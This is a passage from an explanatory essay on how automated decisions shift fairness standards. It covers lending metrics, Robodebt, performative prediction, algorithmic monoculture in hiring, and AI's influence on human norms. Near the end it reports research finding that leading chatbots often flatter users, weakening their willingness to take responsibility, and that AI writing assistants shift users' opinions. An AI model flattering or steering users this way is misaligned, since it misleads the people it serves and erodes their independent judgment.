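In both groups, 80% of flags are correct and the model catches the same share of defaulters. Yet a reliable payer in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. In group A, the model makes 40 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, so it flags 10 of the 50 reliable payers, or 20%. In group B, it makes 16 correct flags and 4 wrong ones, so it flags 4 of the 80 reliable payers, or 5%.

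In general, if *p* is the share of a group that defaults, *q* the precision and *d* the detection rate, the share of reliable payers with a wrong flag is

*d* × (1 − *q*)/*q* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

When *d* and *q* are the same in both groups, this share can also be the same only if the groups have the same default rate *p* or every flag is correct.

The bank could require a 5% rate of wrong flags in group A as well. At the same precision, it could then flag only 12 or 13 people in that group and would catch about 10 of the 50 defaulters instead of 40. Or it could achieve demographic parity by flagging 35 people in each group (the four-fifths rule in American hiring also compares selection rates). It would then miss at least 15 defaulters in group A and flag at least 15 reliable payers in group B.

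Each metric reflects a different view of what the bank owes people. Under equal precision, a model is fair if a flag is equally good evidence about everyone who gets one. Under equal rates of wrong flags, it is fair if reliable payers face the same risk of refusal whatever group they belong to. Under demographic parity, fairness depends on how the groups fare overall. A law that requires only "fair" lending is compatible with all three, so whoever picks the metric also picks a meaning of fairness.

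Often nobody makes that choice carefully. The philosopher Ricky Mouser argues in *Valuation Pipelines in AI* (Blog of the APA, 2025) that researchers settled on a handful of metrics for reasons that have little to do with ethics. Other researchers build on a paper if its data are interesting and easy to get, its metric is simple to calculate, and its results leave room for improvement. Later researchers search quickly for the most popular papers, copy their metrics and try to beat their scores. By the time ethicists or regulators get involved, everyone seems to have already agreed on the metric.

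Mouser offers no data, but the argument is consistent with Tolan's review, which reports that researchers had studied group metrics more than metrics of fairness between individuals and describes the group metrics as easier to apply. Neither work traces a metric from research into the decisions of a particular bank or agency, so it remains unclear how far this copying has changed any standard used in practice.

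### Coding errors and open questions

Several of these cases were ordinary errors that courts can correct. Colorado's cancer rule, Robodebt's averaging and the automatic cancellations all conflicted with a law that had a clear answer. Calo and Citron describe a similar case in Arkansas, where the state replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people with an algorithm that cut an amputee's home care because he had "no foot problems". A federal court stopped the state from using it after officials admitted that they didn't know how it worked.

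Correcting software that departs from the law can take years. Tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases from Australia's Robodebt scheme, but the government kept using it for everyone else. An official misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful, and it ran until 2019. The meaning of the Social Security Act did not change during that time, but most recipients faced a different standard in practice.

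Parliament can also resolve the conflict by changing the law to fit the practice. When Australian pay periods didn't match benefit fortnights, officials often spread a person's earnings across two or more fortnights, which the law didn't allow. *Miscalculation* (Klapdor, 2025), a Parliamentary Library paper, reports that this method, called income apportionment, went back to at least 1991 and that officials couldn't establish when or why it began. It may have affected about 5.5 million debts of 3 million people, according to the Office of Impact Analysis (2025). The office argued that the method was reasonable and that recalculating the debts, which were 19 years old on average, would take thousands of officials many years.

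The *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* then retrospectively validated the practice for the period from July 1991 to December 2020, according to the Department of Social Services' guide. While Parliament was considering the bill, the Ombudsman objected that the bill didn't appear to deal with people whose criminal convictions rested on the wrong sums (Anderson, 2025, *Commonwealth Ombudsman's submission to the Inquiry*). Klapdor doesn't trace the method to software, so the case may only show that offices can alter a rule without software.

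A court can't check code against the law where the law has no answer, and no statute in these cases specifies a fairness metric or what to put in an empty field. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to go on using COMPAS but required written warnings, including one that nobody had yet validated it on the state's own population.

Mulligan and Bamberger propose that courts treat such design choices as policy, and strike them down as arbitrary if the agency can't show that it considered them and had reasons. A judge wouldn't need to define fairness, only to require that someone accountable had tried to. As with policy drift, it is hard to find out enough to bring a challenge. Loomis knew that the tool used gender somehow, but no court could establish how, even though he took his case as far as the Supreme Court.

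## How automated decisions shape later decisions

Programmers and suppliers make most of their choices before a system goes into use. Once it is running, its decisions affect what data its owners collect and sometimes how people behave. If developers retrain the model on those data, its past decisions influence its future ones. This feedback loop can change the standard the system applies in practice, even if nobody changes the law, the target variable or the threshold.

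### Missing outcomes

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it uses a model to estimate each applicant's risk of default and refuses anyone above 10%. Its records include 20 self-employed borrowers under 25, 3 of whom defaulted. The model therefore estimates their risk at 15%, and the bank stops lending to this group. The group's true default rate is 8%, but the bank never finds out because it makes no new loans to them. Retraining the model every month wouldn't help, since each version would rely on the same 20 cases.

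Bad luck of this sort is common. When the true rate is 8%, the chance of three or more defaults among 20 borrowers is about 21%. If a group's true rate is 14% but only one of its first 20 borrowers defaults, the bank keeps lending to the group, and its estimate rises as more borrowers default. Wrong refusals therefore last longer than wrong approvals, and the standard the bank applies in practice ends up stricter than the limit its managers set.

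A loan officer who had seen three young freelancers default might also have turned away the next one. But at a bank with many officers, others would have seen different results by chance, and some of them would have kept lending to young freelancers.

The invented city can't easily check its rejections either, because supervisors rate only the people it hires. If applicants with career breaks would do better than the supplier's old records suggest, the city will have little evidence of this because it hires few of them.

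In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider this failure to explore perhaps the strongest objection to having everyone rely on one algorithm. For example, if the first few recruiters on a recruitment platform happen to scroll past a good candidate's profile, the platform ranks it lower and fewer recruiters see it. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a simple version in which each of 1,000 users chose between two options of unknown quality, picking whichever had the better record so far. If the better option started badly, users dropped it and had no reason to try it again. The users as a whole missed the better option more often when they all shared one record than when separate groups kept their own.

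The bank can break the loop by lending to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. It would probably need several hundred such loans to tell a default rate of 8% from one of 10% with much confidence. A cheaper rule is to judge each group by the lowest default rate compatible with the evidence, which favors groups the bank knows little about. Three defaults among 20 borrowers are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%, so a bank that used the low end of that range would keep lending until it had more evidence. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study by Li and colleagues that tested a rule like this on interview and hiring data from a Fortune 500 company. The rule selected a more diverse set of candidates than rules that simply chose those with the highest estimates.

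Hedden and Raghavan worry, though, that such rules don't suit the system's users, who would make worse choices today so that later users can make better ones. Random approval also treats similar cases differently, which is unfair under the procedural reading of fairness. Using another lender's records would avoid both problems, as long as that lender hadn't refused the same people.

### Predictions that change what they predict

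Sometimes the bank does observe the outcome, but its own decision has altered it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

To state this exactly, let *θ* stand for a model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the data that result when decisions follow that model. Let *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) be the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about a case *Z*. Retraining replaces the current model, *θ*ₜ, with the one that has the smallest average loss on the data that *θ*ₜ produced:

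*θ*ₜ₊₁ = arg min over *θ* of E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₜ).

A model *θ*\* is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model:

*θ*\* = arg min over *θ* of E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*\*).

A stable model is the best available fit to the data that its own use produces. Developers who retrain it on that data get the same model back, so they see no reason to change anything.

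Suppose 5% of a group would default at the bank's lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest enough to add half a point to the default rate. If the model predicts 5%, the default rate becomes 7.5%. After retraining, the model predicts 7.5%, and the default rate rises to 8.75%. The increases shrink with each retraining, and the predicted and actual default rates both settle at 10%. The stable prediction is *a*/(1 − *b*), here 5%/(1 − 0.5), where *a* is the default rate at the lowest interest rate and *b* is the number of points that each predicted point adds to the default rate.

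An auditor who compared these predictions with the outcomes would find that they matched exactly, so the predictions would pass a calibration test. Yet half of the group's risk comes from the bank's pricing. If the bank refuses anyone above 9%, it will eventually stop lending to a group that began well below that limit, and it will then have no further outcomes to observe for that group.

A model can be stable without having the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the stable forecast is 77% heads, and 77% of tosses come up heads. A forecast of 90% would be too high, because only 80% of tosses would then come up heads. Its average squared error would still be lower, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. A lender that sought only the smallest error might likewise prefer a model that pushed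 its customers towards more predictable behaviour, whether or not that was good for them.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the loss function has a suitable shape and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. In the lending example, *b* has to be below 1. They also show that retraining can fail to settle if these conditions don't hold. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) offers an explanation for how retraining can settle when the model's influence is strong. If the outcome depends at least slightly on something the model can't affect, such as the intrinsic quality of a product, this "stable signal" can help retraining settle even when the model's influence is far larger. Settling is less reassuring for borrowers than for engineers, because a model can settle while causing most of the risk it predicts.

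To find out how much of the group's 10% default rate is caused by its higher interest rates, the bank could charge a random sample of the group its lowest rate and count the defaults. It could also use data from a lender that charges everyone the same rate. More data from its ordinary lending would only confirm the 10% figure.

### Many employers, one model

An unlucky estimate does less harm when other lenders make their own estimates. If three banks each judged the young freelancers by a separate set of 20 borrowers, the chance that all three would stop lending to them would be about 1%, compared with 21% if they all bought a score based on the same 20 borrowers.

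Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. If three employers each independently reject 40% of applicants, 6.4% of applicants (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) get three rejections. If the employers share one model and one threshold, all three reject the same 40%.

Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision by a single employer usually wrongs nobody. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but applicants have no general right to a sensible choice. The moral problem arises when the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, shut a person out of many opportunities. This can happen even if the algorithm passes the usual fairness metrics, because it can treat groups equally and still misjudge the same individuals everywhere.

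Hedden and Raghavan reply that the comparison of 6.4% with 40% assumes a fixed cut-off, under which employers with independent models would hire more people in total. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether employers share a model or not. Once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up, even if both use the same ranking.

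The reply is right about the number of people without jobs. But Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared model would probably change which people those are, and for a norm like merit, that matters more than the number. If an applicant with a career break applies to three independent employers, each judges merit in its own way, and one may rate her well. If all three use the same model and it marks her down, she ranks near the bottom of every list, and the jobs may run out before any employer reaches her.

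Employers can also be worse off when they share an algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with some errors, or use a shared algorithm that makes fewer errors. Under two fairly natural conditions, they proved that for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though the two people hired would be better on average if neither firm used it. When both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on the list the first firm used, whereas its own ranking would have added new information. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts, which may do better to meet again and rank the remaining candidates afresh than to hire the second person on its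 original list.

Later work suggests that the loss is usually limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper bound on this loss in a hiring market and finds no serious risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan point out that one algorithm could average the judgments of many. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm chose the best people, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last. But these results measure the quality of the people hired on the assumption that everyone agrees on what quality is, so they can't show whether a shared model has changed what counts as merit.

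### How similar real models are

Buying from a rival supplier is a way out of a monoculture only if the rival's model makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 language models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models also tended to share errors when they came from different companies.

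Kim and colleagues then had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job. They also found that, in a simulated market with a fixed number of jobs, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model, because each successful applicant had several offers to choose from.

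The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may no longer hold. But the link between accuracy and shared errors suggests that better models won't remove the problem by themselves.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The records came from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Most employers didn't share a model, but the models drew on largely the same games, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation with 939 applicants, no one failed every model, but an applicant would have had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of failing everywhere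 below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections fitted the pattern expected if each company had decided independently. They conclude that shared assessment may have produced the extra rejections in the pymetrics data. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the earlier researchers had designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing. If some real applicants are weaker than others, even independent employers will tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they can't tell how much of the 4% is due to such differences.

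Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, come closer to showing a change of standard. They tested ten language models from different companies, using both the base version of each model and the finished version produced by further training. Each version chose between pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age, and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other one.

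The base models excluded 5.6% of candidates and the finished models 17.3%. Much of the increase seems to have a good explanation, since the finished models gave more weight to skills, degrees and job titles, and so their assessments of who was qualified were more alike. But they also chose older candidates 3.6% less often than the base models, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. The finished models excluded 20.1% of candidates over 40, compared with 14.5% of younger candidates.

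Nothing in the study suggests that any of the ten companies wanted to mark down older applicants. If employers used such models to draw up shortlists, older people could be shortlisted less often at many firms at once without anyone deciding that they should be. The experiment doesn't show that this has happened. It used short lists of traits rather than full résumés, and the models were small enough to run on a single chip.

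These results suggest that adding a second model trained on similar data may do little to break the loop, even if it comes from a different company. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms create their own data for the later stages of training instead of relying on common public sets. An employer could also collect different information, for instance through a work sample, or have a person review some applications chosen at random. No single firm can see whether its rejections match everyone else's, so Bone and colleagues want regulators to measure the overlap.

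### A scenario of welfare agents

Monoculture can arise without a shared supplier if systems copy each other's conclusions. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, describe a hypothetical scenario in which this happens among AI agents in a welfare state. They write that, to their knowledge, no welfare system yet uses interacting agents of this kind, and they don't claim that the outcome is inevitable.

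In the scenario, a citizen's software agent applies for a benefit, and an agency's agent estimates the risk of fraud, partly from proxies such as the citizen's neighbourhood. It labels the citizen "high risk", and the agency passes the label to other offices, such as the tax authority and the employment service, without the data behind it. Their agents treat the label as a fact about the person, like an age or an address. Because these agents use similar data and scoring methods, they often reach the same conclusion themselves, and each agency takes the others' agreement as confirmation.

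Repeated flags can mislead officials, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1% of claimants commit fraud, and a model flags 80% of them and 10% of honest claimants. A claimant with one flag has about a 7% chance of being a fraudster. Three flags from equally accurate models with independent errors would raise that chance to about 84%. If the second and third flags only repeat the first, the chance is still about 7%, but an official who sees three agencies agree may well believe it is closer to 84%.

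In the scenario, people with the label then face extra document requests, delays and home visits. More checks uncover more irregularities, which seem to justify the suspicion. Some people stop claiming to avoid trouble, and the system records the fall in claims as a fall in need, so budgets shrink. Eventually officials regard a decision as fair if it matches the other systems' results, although nobody has proposed this standard or written it down.

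Parts of the scenario have precedents. Darius and colleagues draw on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that was used only in poor neighbourhoods and whose risk reports could go to other agencies. They extrapolate the later steps, in which agents develop their own common norms and citizens' agents adapt to them, from research on simulated agents. The scenario can therefore help identify what to watch for, but it can't show how likely any of it is.

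The loop would be easier to break early. An agency could pass on its evidence instead of the label, or have an official assess some claims without seeing what other agencies concluded. Checking a random sample of all claimants would also show how common fraud is among people no system has flagged. Darius and colleagues doubt that individual appeals would be enough once the agencies agree, and they put more hope in organised public opposition, like the opposition to SyRI in the Netherlands.

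## How people adjust their idea of what is normal and fair

Automated decisions can also change what people consider normal and fair. Suppose residents of the invented city notice over several years that applicants with career breaks seldom get municipal jobs. They might come to see this as normal, and later as fair, even if the model stays the same. Psychologists have tested parts of this process, mostly in short experiments on topics other than hiring.

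### What people count as normal

"Normal" can mean common or acceptable, and people tend to mix the two. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, asked 92 people online about 20 subjects, such as how much television people watch in a day. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and a third said what amount was normal. For television, the mean answers were 4.0 hours for the average, 2.3 for the ideal and 3.0 for the normal amount. The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 subjects. Across all 20, the average influenced the normal amount about twice as much as the ideal did.

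Disapproval doesn't always lower people's sense of what is normal. Participants guessed that 35% of students cheat on an exam, thought 4% would be ideal, and put the normal share at 16%. For bullying in middle schools, the perceived average was 28%, the ideal 2% and the normal share 27%. In a larger replication, three of the six topics that had broken the pattern broke it again, so something besides the average and the ideal must also matter.

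These answers don't show that seeing more of something makes it seem more normal. To test that, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called the "stagnar" and showed 302 people 100 stagnars for one second each, with a grade for how well each one worked. They varied both the typical length and the best length. Participants who then had to set a slider to a normal length moved it towards both. Together, the typical and best lengths explained only about 15% of the variation in these participants' answers, so individuals differed a great deal.

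Bear and Knobe acknowledge that there is less evidence for the next step, from "this is normal" to "this is right". Much of it comes from studies of children. Children who were told that the members of a group always eat orange berries concluded that it would be wrong for a member to eat another kind. In their newspaper essay *Caught in the normalisation trap*, Bear and Knobe argue that adults can distinguish what is typical from what is acceptable but usually don't stop to do so. Adults also respond to what other people think. In the experiments in *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating*, participants revised their own beliefs after learning how common those beliefs were.

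If residents of the invented city knew that the shortlisting rate for people with career breaks had fallen from 40% to 24%, their idea of a normal rate would probably fall too. Among residents who think the old rate was fairer, it would probably fall by less than 16 percentage points. But most people would have to learn about the change from scattered cases, such as a neighbour who applied and heard nothing.

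### When unfair treatment becomes common or rare

What people consider unethical can also depend on how often they come across it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 84 Harvard students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Independent raters had judged a third of the early proposals unethical. For half of the students, that share later fell to about 4%. These students began to reject the kind of ambiguous proposals they had accepted earlier. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it caused itching.

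Levari and colleagues found the same pattern with coloured dots. When blue dots became rare, students started calling purple dots blue. They did this even when the researchers had told them that blue dots would become rarer, or had offered $10 to each of the five most consistent students. Medical Xpress (2018) reports Gilbert's conclusion that institutions may need safeguards, because knowing about the effect isn't enough to prevent it.

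The reverse effect is more worrying for silent norm change. In another experiment, the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, and the 22 students called fewer borderline dots blue. By analogy, if unfair rejections became common, people might stop counting the milder ones as unfair. In *Discerning Blue from Purple*, Sunstein (2023) applies this kind of reasoning to law and morality, and asks why people come to accept conduct that once horrified them. But Levari and colleagues tested the reverse effect only with dots, so extending it to unfairness is a guess.

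The original effect could make an improvement hard to see. If a screening tool removed most blatant discrimination from a hiring process, staff might begin to notice subtler kinds and conclude that little had improved. This could mean that they had misjudged the past or that they had reasonably raised their standards. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether it is good for concepts to expand.

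Research on medical images shows that rarity can also have the opposite effect. People who look for a rare disease usually become more reluctant to report it, so they miss more cases. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both effects are reliable, and which one occurs can depend on whether people are told after each answer if they were right. Levari and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to hiring, because their questions had no objectively correct answers and no one tells an official after each rejection whether it was fair.

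### Picking up a model's bias

People who work with a model may adopt its standard. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

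New participants then judged 300 groups of faces, each time giving their own answer before they saw the model's. They had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time in a baseline test without the model. With the model, the figure rose to 56.3% overall and 61.4% in the last block of trials. The effect was large by the usual conventions (Cohen's *d*, which measures a difference in standard deviations, was 0.84). These figures count only the first answers, so participants had learned to judge more as the model did and weren't just deferring to it on each group of faces.

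When people learned from other people's answers instead of the model's, the bias didn't grow. When the researchers told participants that the model was a person, the bias still grew, but less.

The model exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were so inconsistent. If the training answers were random except that 53% of them were "more sad", a model would be right most often by choosing "more sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot trained a model on answers like these, and it always chose "more sad". When they used accurate answers with the same small bias, the model's bias stayed at 3%.

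Judgments of merit are often inconsistent too. If the city's officers had disagreed about many files but leaned slightly against people with career breaks, a model trained on their decisions might lean against those people much more. Officers who worked with the model could then lean further that way themselves, and their later decisions might become training data.

Unlike judgments about job applications, the judgments about faces in this experiment had correct answers. It makes sense to learn from a model that seems better at the task, and Glickman and Sharot found that people's judgments improved when the model was accurate. An officer who sees a screening score usually can't tell whether the model behind it is accurate. *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, a separate study that is a little closer to hiring, found that biased AI readings of people's emotions changed participants'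 impressions of those people.

### Weaker outrage at algorithms

Anger at unfair treatment helps keep a norm in place, because angry people complain, organise and boycott companies. If people are less angry when software is responsible, a change in the standard used in practice may meet less resistance. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. The result also held among more than 150 tech workers in Norway.

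Bigman and colleagues argue that the difference arises because people look for a prejudiced motive behind a discriminatory decision and are less inclined to see one in a machine. They reanalysed a 2017 survey in which 2,090 Americans read about software that would score and rank job applicants without human involvement. About three quarters said they wouldn't apply for such a job, but fewer than 2% of those mentioned unfairness or bias as a reason. Of the people who would apply, 43% thought the process would be fairer.

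The weaker outrage could have legal consequences. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable if an algorithm caused the discrimination. Companies also got less praise when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did. An earlier draft reported that people were more willing to endorse racial stereotypes after an algorithm had discriminated, as if its decisions were evidence about the group. That would be direct evidence of a change in belief, but the published abstract mentions legal liability instead, so the stereotype result needs more caution.

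A later conference poster co-written by one of the same researchers, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), contradicts the explanation for the weaker outrage. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a person who committed the same discriminatory act. The poster's abstract doesn't report outrage itself. How people react may depend on what they already know about the software or the company behind it. In one of the earlier studies, people were angrier when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had built the algorithm.

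### AI-written reasons and "value drift"

A language model can also supply the reasons for a decision. Bate and Lloyd, in *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, argue that this can change an organisation's values without anyone breaking a rule. They call the process "value drift": staff fit their work around whatever the software does quickly and persuasively, and their sense of what is acceptable slowly changes with it. (Policy drift, by contrast, needs no change in anyone's values.)

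Bate and Lloyd, who teach management at the University of Auckland, give the example of a manager who has a model draft an employee's performance feedback to avoid a difficult conversation. The text is smoother, but it is harder to find the manager's judgment in it or to hold anyone responsible. In another example, a policy team uses a model to justify a contested decision, and the polished result makes the trade-offs less visible. Each use seems helpful, so no one objects. Bate and Lloyd compare this to how social media changed what many younger people regard as private.

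Something similar could happen in the invented city. An officer used to explain a rejection by writing that the applicant had run an archive alone for six years but had never managed staff. In a model's draft, the reason might be that other candidates showed closer alignment with the requirements of the role. The applicant can dispute the officer's reason, perhaps by pointing out that she supervised volunteers, but there is almost nothing to dispute in the model's. If every file contains reasons like the model's, new officers may learn to see them as proper and the older kind as blunt.

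Bate and Lloyd give examples but no measurements. Research on the wider subject is new and changing quickly, according to McLoughlin's *Living Above The Algorithm* (2026). Of the 46 papers McLoughlin reviewed on how AI becomes normal and how it makes other things seem normal, 37 dated from 2025 or 2026. McLoughlin also warns that people can mistake what is normal for what is legitimate.

Experiments show that AI-assisted writing and advice can influence opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their own views on policy issues. It also cites Salvi and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when it was given basic facts about the people it was addressing.

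Advice about personal conflicts bears more directly on fairness. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises research that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. They found that flattering answers were common across leading models and could make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, while increasing their trust in the model and dependence on it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether he treated a colleague fairly might therefore hold himself to a lower standard afterwards. But the research covers what individuals think and intend to do, and doesn't test whether an organisation's idea of a good reason has changed.

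If AI does change people's values, it also changes the standard by which they judge AI. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this "performative target shift", after performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is about. Großmann suggests, for example, that wide use of AI systems may make people more willing to let such systems act on their own. So if complaints about the city's screening model fell every year, the model might have become fairer, or residents might have come to expect less.

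### A model of values that lag behind

Bate and Lloyd expect AI to move values. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, describe a way in which it could hold them still. They built a mathematical model of people whose personal AI assistants learn their values and then influence them. A person's values are a point in a space with many dimensions, but one dimension is enough to see how it works, such as how much allowance an employer should make for a career break. The model uses these symbols:

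- *E* is the "environment", the values that would serve people best in current conditions.
- *V* is the values that the user holds.
- *M* is the assistant's estimate of the user's values.
- *v* is how far *E* moves in each time step.
- *w* is how strongly experience pulls the user towards *E*.
- *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards *M*.
- *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its estimate.

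For a single user, leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, the rules for each step are:

*V*(*t*+1) = *V*(*t*) + *α*[*M*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)] + *w*[*E*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)]

*M*(*t*+1) = *M*(*t*) + *λ*[*V*(*t*) − *M*(*t*)]

The assistant estimates the user's values as a moving average of what she has valued in the past. When conditions change, her experience leads her to adjust her values, but the assistant draws her back towards her old ones.

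If *E* moves steadily, the user and the assistant eventually move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. The assistant's estimate moves by *v* per step only if *λ*(*V* − *M*) = *v*, so it stays *v*/*λ* behind the user. The user moves by *v* per step only if the pull of experience, *w*(*E* − *V*), exceeds the assistant's backward pull, *αv*/*λ*, by exactly *v*. Her lag is therefore

*E* − *V* = (*v*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*).

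Tomašev and colleagues write the lag in the equivalent form (*α* + *λ*)*v*/(*λw*). With *v* = 0.01, *w* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.05, a user whose assistant has no influence (*α* = 0) lags by 0.1, or ten steps. With *α* = 0.2, she lags by 0.5, or fifty steps. If the assistant had the same influence but learned four times as fast (*λ* = 0.2), her lag would be 0.2.

The user may not notice that anything is wrong. The distance between her values and the assistant's estimate is *v*/*λ*, or 0.2 in this example, whether *α* is 0 or 0.2. An assistant that increases her lag fivefold therefore seems no more out of date than one that doesn't influence her. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", because people decide whether to rely on the assistant by how well it matches them, even when both have fallen behind.

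The result depends heavily on what the assistant pulls the user towards. In this model, that is always a record of the past, so any influence increases the lag. An assistant that told its user how conditions were changing would pull her towards *E* instead and could shorten the lag. The basic model also keeps the strength of the pull constant, so although a user becomes less likely to use an assistant that misjudges her, its influence on her values doesn't weaken.

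Tomašev and colleagues also assume that *E* always moves in the right direction. They acknowledge that the change could be harmful, such as an erosion of human rights protections, and that an assistant anchoring people to their earlier values might then protect them. They give everyone an assistant with the same settings, which they chose for the simulations instead of estimating from real users. The figures of 0.1 and 0.5 therefore illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

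In one extension, institutions respond to what people value. If *κ* is the strength of that response and *v*₀ is the speed at which outside forces alone would move the environment, its actual speed settles at

*v*₀ / [1 + (*κ*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*)].

With the same settings as before (*v*₀ = 0.01 and *κ* = 0.1), the environment moves at half of its outside speed without the assistant's pull, and at a sixth with *α* = 0.2. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because people hold back institutions as well as themselves. The slowdown would be easy to miss, since the environment slows along with the user and her lag behind it grows only from 0.05 to about 0.08.

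Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should reduce its influence when its user has fallen far behind current conditions. They accept that, in practice, the software would have to use proxy signals to estimate which values suit those conditions. The choice of proxy would partly determine which changes in values count as progress, much as the choice of target variable partly determines what counts as merit.

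Another extension adds a pull towards values the developer has chosen. This makes groups with different values more alike, even if they have little influence on one another. This extension is also closer to what Bate and Lloyd have in mind, since many offices may use the same language model to draft their reasons. An assistant that learns from each user would tend to slow change, while one that brings the same standard to everyone could cause it. Many real assistants probably do some of both, and we can't tell from the model which effect is stronger.

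### From short experiments to lasting change

Lasting change in a society is hard to infer from experiments like these. The students in Levari and colleagues' study changed their judgments within a single session, and in either direction. Concepts that shift this easily may shift back just as easily once conditions change. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of judgments about skin lesions, found that the effects of prevalence persisted from one block of trials to the next, but that is a short time compared with the years over which a norm changes.

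In an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024), cited by Tomašev and colleagues, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But that AI gave people arguments against a particular belief, whereas a screening model gives no arguments and could influence the public only through the results that people happen to see.

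Participants in a laboratory also see hundreds of examples in a row with little else to guide them, whereas city residents see a few outcomes a year and hear about them from friends, newspapers and campaigners. Some of these people may insist that the outcomes are unfair, as American women's organisations did in the 1970s when lenders treated women as poor risks. Officers who see the model's scores every day are more like Glickman and Sharot's participants, so their standards might change well before the public's.

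A society's norms can also change without many individuals changing their minds, because younger people replace older ones. Tomašev and colleagues keep the same population throughout their simulations and acknowledge that this leaves out the effect of new generations. The psychological experiments also leave it out, since they measure changes in people who already have a view. An officer who joins the city's personnel department in year 10 has never read applications without the model's scores. The only shortlisting rate she has known for people with career breaks is 24%, so she can see it as normal without having lowered her expectations.

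## Credit scoring and the meaning of fair treatment

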